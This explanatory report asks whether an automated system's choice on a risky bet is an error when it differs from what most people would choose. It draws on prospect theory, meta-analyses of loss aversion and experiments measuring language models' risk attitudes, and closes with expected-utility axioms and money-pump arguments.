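# When an Automated Decision Differs from What People Would Choose: Judging Whether It Is an Error

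## What counts as a typical human choice, and what as an error?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when outcomes are uncertain. Psychologists and economists have found that people depart from its standard model in systematic ways. The best known is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Automated systems now make or recommend many risky choices, and they need not share this tendency. When a system chooses differently from most people, it may be faulty, it may have corrected a human mistake, or it may treat risk differently in a way that nobody has good grounds to criticize.

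A player can accept or decline a bet on a fair coin toss that loses $100 on heads and wins $150 on tails. According to the usual account of loss aversion, most people decline. A machine that decides for the player accepts, because the average payoff is $25 (half of $150 minus half of $100).

The machine's choice is then a departure, which means that it differs from what most people choose in the same situation, without implying fault. An error is a choice that is worse than an available alternative by a stated normative standard, that is, a rule or aim for judging choices good or bad. Experiments on people can show whether accepting is a departure, but a count of how many people refuse does not supply the standard needed to call it an error.

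### Two theories with different jobs

Expected utility theory is the usual normative theory of choice under risk. In the notation that Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, use, the expected utility of a gamble G is

EU(G) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible outcome, pᵢ is its probability, and u(xᵢ) is its utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the agent. Σ means adding up the products over all the outcomes. According to the theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest total. The outcomes are normally states of total wealth, so a player who owns $1,000 compares $900 and $1,150 with the $1,000 they already have.

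The theory doesn't specify the shape of u, though the shape matters a lot. Lejarraga and Hertwig use the square root of wealth, so each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. Someone with €1,000 loses 1.62 units of utility if they lose €100 and gains 1.54 units if they win €100. Someone with only €100 loses 10 units and gains 4.1. In both cases the loss changes utility more than the equal gain does, but the difference shrinks as wealth rises.

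With the same curve, a player with $1,000 gets an average utility of 31.96 from accepting the running gamble and 31.62 from declining, and so should accept. A player with $100 gets 7.91 from accepting and 10 from declining, and so should decline. The recommended choice changes at a total wealth of $156.25. Expected utility theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether the machine should accept. An agent that judges gambles only by their average payoff is called risk-neutral, and its u is a straight line, but the theory allows many other curves.

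Prospect theory has a different job. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979, and revised it in 1992, to describe how people in fact choose. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss its formula looks similar:

V(G) = Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

V(G) is the value of the gamble to the person, and xᵢ is now a gain or a loss measured from a reference point, which is often the person's current wealth. The value function v has two branches:

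v(x) = x^α when x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β when x < 0

The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly people lose sensitivity as gains and losses grow. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. If the exponents are equal, λ is the weight on a loss divided by the weight on a gain of the same size, so λ = 1 means equal weight. Using the values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 (0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ), Lejarraga and Hertwig calculate that a gain of €100 adds 58 units of value and a loss of €100 subtracts 129. These amounts are the same whether the person has €1,000 or €100,000 in the bank.

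The remaining piece, w, turns a probability into the weight that a person gives it. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 sets of prospect-theory estimates from 166 papers and found Tversky and Kahneman's own form the most common:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much people distort probabilities. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Imai and colleagues put average sensitivity to probability at 0.68, on a scale where 1 means no distortion. Setting γ to 0.68 for illustration gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%, an even chance about 45% and a 99% chance about 94%. The distortion hardly matters in the running gamble, where both sides have a probability of one half. If people weight the probabilities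 of gains and losses alike, it shrinks both sides equally and cannot turn a refusal into an acceptance.

Expected utility theory and prospect theory can predict different choices between the same two options. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Prospect Theory*, gives an example from Kahneman. Anthony owns $1 million and Betty owns $4 million. Each can choose either to own $2 million for certain or to take an equal chance of owning $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility curve, expected utility theory predicts that they will make the same choice, because the final outcomes are the same. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony, who sees a gain, will take the sure $2 million, and that Betty, who sees a loss, will gamble. People behave more as prospect theory predicts, but the textbook adds that matching human choices better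 does not make a theory the best one for an artificial agent to follow.

### How strong is loss aversion?

To see what the running gamble is worth to a typical person, it helps to simplify. Set both exponents to 1, so that value rises in a straight line on each side of zero, and leave the probabilities undistorted. The gamble then scores

½ × 150 − λ × ½ × 100 = 75 − 50λ

The score is positive when λ is below 1.5 and negative when it is above. (With exponents of 0.88, the threshold drops to 1.43.) Whether the typical person refuses therefore depends on whether the typical λ is above 1.5, and researchers disagree about that.

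For a long time the standard figure was Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, which puts the gamble at −37.5. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) note in a working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, that this figure is the median for only 25 graduate students, who made choices without real money at stake. The published version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, instead uses an average over 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean λ is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At 1.955 the running gamble scores −22.75, a clear refusal.

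With two other averages for loss aversion, the gamble scores above zero. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a mean of 1.31, which gives the gamble a score of +9.5. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data, keeping only the lotteries in which gains and losses were of equal size and did not follow a set order. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, report the result as 1.07, too close to 1 to count as significant loss aversion. At 1.07 the gamble scores +21.5, nearly as high as for the risk-neutral machine.

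Part of the gap comes from the estimates each team used. Brown and colleagues drew on laboratory and field experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows, and took each estimate as published. Walasek and his co-authors included only published experiments on gambles that mix gains with losses, and only where they could get the raw data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They then fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data, with a single exponent for gains and losses.

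The single exponent matters because λ depends on the unit of money if α and β differ, as Brown and colleagues point out. With α at 0.67 and β at 0.71, a person refuses the running gamble if their λ exceeds 1.09 for amounts in dollars, but 0.91 for the same amounts in cents. A λ from a study with two exponents is therefore hard to compare with a λ from a study with one.

The mean λ is also pulled up by a few high values, because some people are extremely averse to losses and nobody can have a λ below zero. Brown and colleagues' working paper has 85 cases in which a study gave both the mean and the median of its participants' λ. The means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The median is the relevant figure for judging what most people choose. A λ of 1.71 still leads to refusal, but the decision is much closer, with a score of −10.5.

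Researchers also dispute how experimenters measure loss aversion. In a common procedure, participants accept or reject each gamble in a list, where every gamble offers the same gain but the losses get larger. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that such lists produce loss aversion by themselves. One earlier list offered a gain of $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss exceeded the gain, so any refusal raises the estimate of loss aversion (λ), and participants who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

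Six online studies with about 2,400 people tested how the design of an experiment affects measured loss aversion (λ, where a value above 1 means losses weigh more than gains). The mean λ was 1.59 when small losses were listed in rising order and 1.32 when the same items were shuffled. When the list was also balanced, with losses of $4 to $8 around a gain of $6, the mean dropped to 0.92, and 50.7% of participants took an even bet to win or lose $6. Wording had a smaller effect. Participants who could "accept" or "reject" the small gambles had a mean λ of 1.00, against 0.84 for those who chose between the gamble and getting nothing. Ert and Erev, in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, had already listed the accept-or-reject wording among six features of experiments that make loss-averse choices more likely.

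The size of the stakes mattered most. About half of the participants took an even bet on $20, but only 34.5% took one on $40 and 33.5% took one on $100. In the studies with losses averaging $100, the mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.54. These results do not fit the usual form of prospect theory, which has one λ for all amounts.

Some claims about the effect of lists are uncertain. Walasek and Stewart (2015) reported that loss aversion disappears when the gains and losses on offer span the same range. André and de Langhe (2021) reject the finding because λ was estimated from different gambles in different conditions. A later analysis of acceptance rates for gambles common to all conditions still showed a strong effect of context. Brown and colleagues found few study design features associated with much higher or lower estimates, and the features they coded explain only 14.4% of the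 variation between observations. But a comparison across studies, like theirs, is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that shuffles a list for only some participants. Zeif and Yechiam's experiments mostly used hypothetical money, though, and when they used real payments for the $6 gamble, people were more willing to take it.

Selective publication could also explain the high average. In Brown and colleagues' model, the average for unpublished papers is roughly 1.7, about 0.27 lower than for published ones. The difference is not statistically significant, and 1.7 is still above 1.5.

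| Source of λ | λ | Score of the running gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on gains and losses | 1 | +25 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, equal-sized and unordered amounts | 1.07 | +21.5 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, refitted raw data | 1.31 | +9.5 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses averaging $100 | 1.54 | −2 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean of the literature | 1.955 | −22.75 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 25 students | 2.25 | −37.5 |

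Whether the machine departs from the typical choice depends on which estimate of λ is used. The estimate of 1.07 is probably too low here, since it comes from bets with equal amounts on both sides, while the running gamble has unequal amounts and a loss of $100. The estimate of 1.955 draws partly on many lists of the kind that push λ up. Zeif and Yechiam's 1.54 comes from stakes of about the right size, and it implies that people would be almost indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. In their data, 44.8% of participants took a similar gamble, an even chance to win $100 or lose $70. The running gamble has a slightly better ratio of gain to loss, with $1.50 to win for each dollar at risk instead of $1.43, but also a bigger loss. The best guess seems to be that a modest majority would refuse the running gamble.

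If the amounts are divided by 25, the player loses $4 or wins $6. Half of Zeif and Yechiam's participants would risk $6 to win $6, and more of them accepted as the possible loss shrank. Most people accept the gamble at this scale, so a machine that refused it would differ from the typical human choice.

### Where an error can sit

Suppose most people do refuse the $100 gamble and the machine accepts it. If something has gone wrong, there are three places where it could have happened.

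The machine may be wrong about the options. It treats the coin as fair, but the coin may be bent. At a 40% chance of tails the average payoff is zero, and at 35% the player loses an average of $12.50 a toss. A risk-neutral machine that accepts the bet on the bent coin has calculated correctly from a false probability.

A machine may have the wrong aim. It may be good at maximising average dollars when the player needs $100 for Friday's rent. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a medical example, in which a company sells a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program's advice may reflect the values of the company, the doctor, society or the patient, who may all want different things. Patients also differ in how much pain they would accept to stay alert, or how much discomfort for a somewhat longer life. The textbook therefore advises anyone who builds such a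 system to find out both what is true and what the person values, which are separate inquiries.

The machine may also have true beliefs and the right aim but fail to pick the best option for that aim. Suppose its designers set it to weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains, as the average study participant does. The gamble then scores −22.75, so the machine should decline it. If it accepts because it dropped the factor or mixed up a sign, it went wrong in getting from its aim to its choice.

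An observer cannot tell from one acceptance which of these has happened. A machine that weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains will also accept, without any arithmetic error, if it believes that tails comes up more than about 57% of the time. Its choice looks the same as that of a risk-neutral machine that correctly believes the coin is fair. Likewise, a person who refuses may dislike losses or may distrust whoever is holding the coin. An observer of a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, also has to work back from its choices, as Yechiam and Tarabeih did when they arrived at a λ of 1.09 for ChatGPT-4o.

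The three faults also call for different evidence. Tossing the coin enough times will expose a false belief about it, and anyone who knows the machine's aim and beliefs can check its calculation by redoing it. A wrong aim is harder to establish because the critic needs a standard independent of that aim, and there are several possible standards.

By the standard of consistency, a choice is an error if it clashes with the agent's other choices, as it would if the machine took this gamble and then turned down the same one with a $200 prize. By the player's considered preferences, accepting is an error if the player would still want to refuse after understanding the odds and thinking it over. A welfare standard concerns what makes the player's life go well, which may not be what the player wants, even on reflection. One can also measure outcomes by comparing what players end up with over many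 such gambles when the machine decides and when they decide for themselves. Lastly, there may be a standard independent of human judgement, in which case the machine could be right to accept even if everyone would refuse when fully informed and in no hurry.

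## Do automated systems choose differently from people?

Whether an automated system takes this report's example gamble, which loses $100 or wins $150 on the toss of a fair coin, depends mostly on how its designers built it. Some systems maximise an objective that a person wrote down, while others learn to reproduce human choices. Language models learn from text and then receive further training, but none of this directly sets their attitude to risk, so researchers need experiments to find out how they choose.

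### What to expect from each design

A system that maximises average payoff accepts every gamble that pays more on average than it costs, including the running gamble. It should therefore choose differently from people wherever their choices depend on loss aversion or distorted probabilities. For example, it will accept favourable bets that many people refuse and decline lottery tickets that many people buy. These differences result from the objective rather than the maximising, since a designer can also write loss aversion into the objective.

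A system trained on records of human choices should refuse when most people refuse. If it chooses differently, it probably copied badly or met a situation unlike the ones in its records. It will also copy any mistakes in those records.

One way to imitate people's choices is to ask a language model to answer as them. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini with 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing who had made choices between lotteries. In one of the Sydney questions, people chose between a sure 8 and an even chance of 0.5 or 20, which is worth 10.25 on average. The researchers gave each model a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told it to answer as that person. Both models were more risk-averse than the real respondents, ChatGPT-4o more so than o1-mini, whereas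 a system that maximised the average payoff would be less risk-averse than the respondents. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese made the match worse, even though Chinese is closer to what those respondents speak every day.

The way a language model is trained gives mixed evidence about whether it will choose as people do when it answers as itself. Its training text contains many examples of people turning down risky bets, but also many textbooks that show how to calculate an average payoff. Developers then usually adjust the model according to which answers people rate highly. They also train many models, called reasoning models, to work through problems step by step before answering.

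### Training methods that borrow from prospect theory

Some researchers have built human attitudes to risk into training. Machine learning normally looks for the model with the lowest expected loss, which is the numerical penalty for wrong outputs, averaged over many examples. *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* replaces this average with measures inspired by cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, and reports better results on other aims such as fairness.

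Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a 2024 method for training language models, uses answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It scores them with a value curve modelled on prospect theory. The curve has a reference point and separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers.

Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* describes humanline, a later method by Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Kawin Ethayarajh that borrows the human distortion of probabilities. Developers can train a model "offline", on a fixed set of examples, or "online", where the model keeps producing new answers and a scoring system rates them. Online training works better but costs more. The three researchers found evidence that it also distorts the probabilities of the model's outputs much as people distort chances, so they added this distortion to offline training. Humanline regularly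 updates the older copy of the model against which training compares the current one, and it puts uneven limits on how far the model can adjust its predictions.

On tasks such as writing a professional email, a model with ordinary offline training beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo just over 15% of the time. With humanline, the model won about 25% of the time, similar to online training. In mathematics, humanline reached the same accuracy as online training, about 59%, while sampling new training problems 64 times less often. The researchers say they observed humanline matching online training but cannot guarantee that it will, and they consider prospect theory one of several possible explanations.

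Training a model in these ways does not necessarily make it refuse risky bets, because the "losses" in training are not money lost on a coin toss. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a loss is an answer that somebody marked as undesirable, and in risk minimisation it is a wrong prediction. A developer could weight bad answers very heavily and still end up with a model that accepts the gamble in the running example, because it has learned to avoid bad answers and calculates that accepting is a good one.

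### What language models choose

Experimenters have found the sharpest divide between reasoning models and ordinary conversational ones. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 paid participants in the United States the same choices between gambles. Some versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. Others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs and left the odds to be worked out. The researchers also varied the order of the two options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They compared both the models and the people with a hypothetical agent that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff.

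They then measured the correlation between choices across all these versions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 0.86 and 1 against the payoff-maximising agent. Their conversational counterparts (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.5, and the human participants scored 0.14. None of these models chose much like people, although Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

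The human score is probably low partly because people tend not to choose the option with the highest average in gambles of this kind, and there were only three basic pairs. The difference between conversational and reasoning models is better supported because it also appears between closely related models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved like a conversational model, while the version with extra training in mathematics behaved like a reasoning model.

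Conversational models also changed their choices when the options swapped places, and the switch from gains to losses affected them more than it affected people. This matters when judging whether their differences from people are errors. Preferring a sure $50 to a gamble reflects an attitude to risk that others may or may not share, but a system that prefers the $50 only when it is listed first doesn't have a defensible attitude to risk.

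Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, reached a similar conclusion by switching step-by-step reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, models from several families complied more often with the axioms behind expected utility theory. The researchers then looked closely at one small model, Qwen3-4B. It switched from almost never gambling to almost always gambling at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. It hardly distorted probabilities and showed little loss aversion, but like people, it strongly disliked bets with unknown odds.

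The model's near-neutrality toward risk was easy to change. When the researchers prompted it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A model's attitude to risk therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a measurement from one prompt may not hold for another.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports how nine models chose between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The fitted loss-aversion coefficient (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, taking 83.5% of the favourable gambles, and Llama 3.1 70B took 73%.

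The remaining two models show that a λ near 1 can come from something close to guessing as well as from accurate calculation. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 53.6% of the time even when gambling had the lower average payoff. Llama 4 Maverick seldom took it whether the odds were good (31.9%) or bad (22.8%), and none of the formulas the researchers tried fitted its choices well.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. When the models rated one amount at a time, nearly all of them rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts did, so a model's rating of how a loss would feel is poor evidence of how it will choose.

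For small bets, the nine models may not differ from people. The stakes were £12 at most, and the models' range of λ includes 0.92, people's average in Zeif and Yechiam's balanced list of small bets. Marks and Vollberg compare the models with the standard human estimates of 2.25 and 1.96, and by that comparison the models seem unusually tolerant of losses. If the models' λ stayed the same for larger amounts, the running gamble would score anywhere from +31 (at 0.88) to −4.5 (at 1.59), and most models in the range would accept a bet that a modest majority of people probably refuse. That can't be assumed, because people's λ rises with the stakes.

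Many recent language models show less loss aversion than is usually estimated for people, or none. These results also count against a general claim by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), who argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models exaggerate human biases and that the problem tends to grow with each generation. Their evidence is mostly about social prejudice.

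### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments do find human patterns in language models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample can prove.

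One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky and has two parts:

- You receive $1,000, and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000.
- You receive $2,000, and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000.

Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure amount both times in every run. On the question about loss aversion, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always gave the answer that Bini and colleagues class as rational. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer in 66% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%.

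Large models were about 33 percentage points less likely than smaller models of the same generation to answer questions about preferences rationally, but 24 points more likely to answer questions about beliefs rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback makes the larger models' preferences more like people's, and that more data and computing power make these models better at statistics, but did not test either idea.

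The distinction helps in judging whether a departure from people's choices is an error. If a model treats a small sample as weak evidence and most people don't, the model is right, because facts settle how much a sample proves, though they don't settle how much someone should mind losing $100.

The finding that large models are less rational about risk seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found that larger models usually come closer both to people and to the payoff-maximising agent. This is partly because the twelve models Bini and colleagues tested are older, and none is a reasoning model. The two teams also define "rational" differently. In the two-part question, the sure amount and the gamble are both worth $1,500 on average, so a risk-neutral machine has no reason to prefer either. Bini and colleagues count only one pair of answers as rational, the sure amount both times. They class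 choosing the gamble both times as "other", although expected utility theory permits it for an agent that likes risk. An agent that perfectly maximises average payoff could therefore score badly on their test and still score perfectly on Ge and colleagues' measure.

The wording of a question also affects what models choose, even reasoning models. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote stories in which three options had the same average payoff but different amounts of risk. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 85.6% of the time when their team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the score was level. They also took more risks under threat of loss in stories about a maritime crisis and a border dispute. The pattern reversed in a story about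 changing careers, where the models chose the safe option 87.2% of the time when facing a loss and 41.6% of the time when facing a gain. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the numbers, the effect of gains and losses disappeared.

Payne concludes that models pick up attitudes to risk from the language people use about particular subjects. That fits the career result, which a general aversion to losses would not predict. But his paired stories differ in more than their wording. In the losing version of the championship game, the team is 15 points down with two minutes left. A coach in that position has good reason to try something desperate, so some of what Payne counts as bias may be a sensible reading of the story.

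Payne's experiment also measures something other than λ. In prospect theory, people gamble when every option is a loss mainly because each additional loss matters less to them. A model can therefore weigh gains and losses equally in a mixed bet like the running gamble and still take more risks when it faces only losses.

The method of fitting λ accounts for another conflict. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a higher λ than people, while GPT-4o did not differ significantly. The task was a card game with four decks, two that pay well at first but lose money in the long run and two that pay less per card but come out ahead. Players are not told this and have to learn it from wins and penalties.

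In this game, λ describes how strongly a player reacts to a penalty while learning. The researchers estimated it together with how fast the player learns and how consistently they choose. All five models beat the 120 people who played, and a strong reaction to penalties may have helped them leave the bad decks sooner. That reaction is weak evidence of whether they would refuse a bet whose odds they already know. In a different game, Li and colleagues stated the odds, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of what they had whether the chance of winning was 60% or 90%. People bet cautiously at poor odds and raised their bets as the odds improved.

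Finally, a model may have learned the answer to a famous question from its training text without learning the principle behind it. Between 30 September and 5 October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested for this in Jev 1.13.0, a system that returns choices and probabilities instead of text (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). One well-known problem asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. Jev answered the classic version correctly all 500 times and a reworded version incorrectly all 500 times.

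Jev also seemed unaffected by whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. It chose the certain option in every response about gains and in 97% of responses about losses, whereas in the original human study the share of people choosing it fell from 72% to 22%. Yet the probability Jev assigned to the risky option rose by about 34 percentage points when the classic question described losses, and fell by about 11 points in a reworded version. Both shifts would affect software that acts on these probabilities, but software that uses only Jev's final choice would miss them. The same doubt about familiar questions applies to Bini and colleagues' results, since they took their questions from classic studies, whereas Payne wrote new scenarios and Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of well-known gambles.

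### Copying a bias from text

Yechiam and Tarabeih investigated how human biases get into language models. Their four studies used ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with 100 separate runs per condition for each model.

In Study 1, each model read a prompt about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt stated that people prefer one of them and would, for example, take 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of either currency with equal chances and a sure amount of one currency. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference, taking the sure amount if it was in the favoured currency and the lottery if it was not. When the sure amount was only 5, 17% of runs still followed that preference, even though taking the sure amount halved the average payoff.

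That could be reasonable, since people may have had a good reason to prefer Tenits. In Study 2, people's choices gave no evidence of such a reason, because they took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The models copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before, and in every run ChatGPT-4o treated it as a real preference in its written answers.

Study 3 examined loss aversion. The models were given a description of an invented experiment with coin-toss bets that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version, most participants refused to risk $5 to win $6, and in the other, most were willing to risk $6. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then chose which of the bets they would accept themselves.

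Study 4 replaced the invented experiment with real research on how loss-averse people are. Some runs received the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion, and others received Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis, which reports almost none. ChatGPT-4o read the full papers in a further round.

| Text in the prompt | λ of ChatGPT-4o | λ of Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
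| Invented experiment, loss-averse people, 10,583 participants | 1.257 | 1.742 |
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people, 43 participants | 1.218 | 1.742 |
| Invented experiment, gain-seeking people, 10,583 participants | 1.072 | 0.940 |
| Invented experiment, gain-seeking people, 43 participants | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| Brown and colleagues, abstract | 1.785 | 1.170 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, abstract | 1.043 | 1.047 |
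| Brown and colleagues, full paper | 1.519 | not tested |
| Yechiam and Zeif, full paper | 1.082 | not tested |

The number of participants made almost no difference, although 43 people are much weaker evidence than 10,583. ChatGPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 when it was given no research to read. The abstract reporting the strongest human bias therefore made the model much more biased, even though the abstract describes loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction.

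Another possible explanation for Study 4 is that models that read about loss-averse people and then chose like them were just following instructions, since the prompt told them to answer using only the text provided. An experiment by Bini and colleagues helps test this explanation because it used the opposite instruction. They told models to think of themselves as rational investors, gave them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the rational-investor instruction alone, rational answers fell by about 29% and typically human answers rose by about 20%.

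Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information got in the way, but the long instructions they tried for calculating expected utility simply failed to help. A description of human bias did more harm, which looks more like copying than information overload. The effect was smaller when Yechiam and Tarabeih had ChatGPT-4o answer all the bets together instead of one at a time. The reported human behaviour then changed its choices only where the possible win and loss were equal, so copying did not lower its average payoff.

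These experiments give a reason not to judge automated decisions by whether they match what most people would do. At a λ of 1.09, the running gamble scores +20.5, so ChatGPT-4o would be expected to accept it. After the model reads one abstract, λ is 1.785 and the score is −14.25, so it would be expected to refuse. (Both figures assume that λ carries over from $6 bets to $100 bets.) If most people refuse, the abstract has brought the model into line with them without any change in the coin, the stakes or the player's needs. A report of gain-seeking people would have pushed the model the other way. The model's agreement with people therefore adds no evidence that refusing is right, because that agreement comes from the abstract it read.

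Disagreement doesn't prove a fault either. A reasoning model that accepts the gamble has most likely calculated the average payoff correctly, but it is an open question whether it should maximise the average payoff for this player.

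## Does breaking expected utility theory make a choice an error?

Neither accepting nor refusing the running gamble breaks expected utility theory on its own, because each choice is best for some utility curve. An agent breaks the theory when no single utility curve fits all its preferences. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is always an error, and much depends on which part of the theory the agent breaks.

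### The four axioms

An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy four rules, called axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends them as requirements of rationality. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
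- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C, as long as C is equally likely in both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B.

A coffee drinker who cares only about taste breaks transitivity if they can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but prefer three lumps to one. Someone breaks independence if they choose a certain $1 million over an even chance of $3 million, but choose a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three risk of getting nothing added to each. Someone breaks continuity if they would like a second candy bar but would not accept even the tiniest chance of sudden death to get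 it.

Gustafsson takes completeness to require that a person be able to rank any two options when asked, much as a calculator can work out a sum it hasn't stored. Completeness sounds like the most demanding requirement because nobody has already ranked every possible pair.

Mathematicians have proved that preferences satisfying all four axioms fit some utility curve. As *There are no coherence theorems* stresses, the proof doesn't show that an agent who breaks an axiom loses anything by it. Defenders of the axioms need a further argument. They have mainly argued that agents who break the axioms can end up paying for nothing, and that agents who maximise expected utility do better in the long run.

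### Money pumps

An agent is a money pump if its preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean offers a job candidate three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each higher rank means only $500 less in salary. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the higher rank. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post and another $20 to get the full professorship back, losing $60 in total.

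A candidate who sees all three offers coming can avoid this by making one swap and stopping at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship and leave, for a fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying.

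The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post because they prefer it to the full professorship. One step earlier, they would take the associate post, because refusing it means ending up as an assistant professor. At the start, they are therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee. If the fee is small, the candidate pays it, although the contract was free all along.

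A candidate could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this escape because he assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, which gives the candidate no reason to turn down the assistant post at the end. The assumption is plausible, but people sometimes keep to a plan after they have come to prefer something else, and few would call them irrational. Keeping to a plan might be easier for an automated system, since its designers can program it to do so.

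The money-pump argument is most convincing against circular preferences. Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but some need extra assumptions. For continuity he offers only something close to a money pump, so the case for that axiom is weaker.

### The long run

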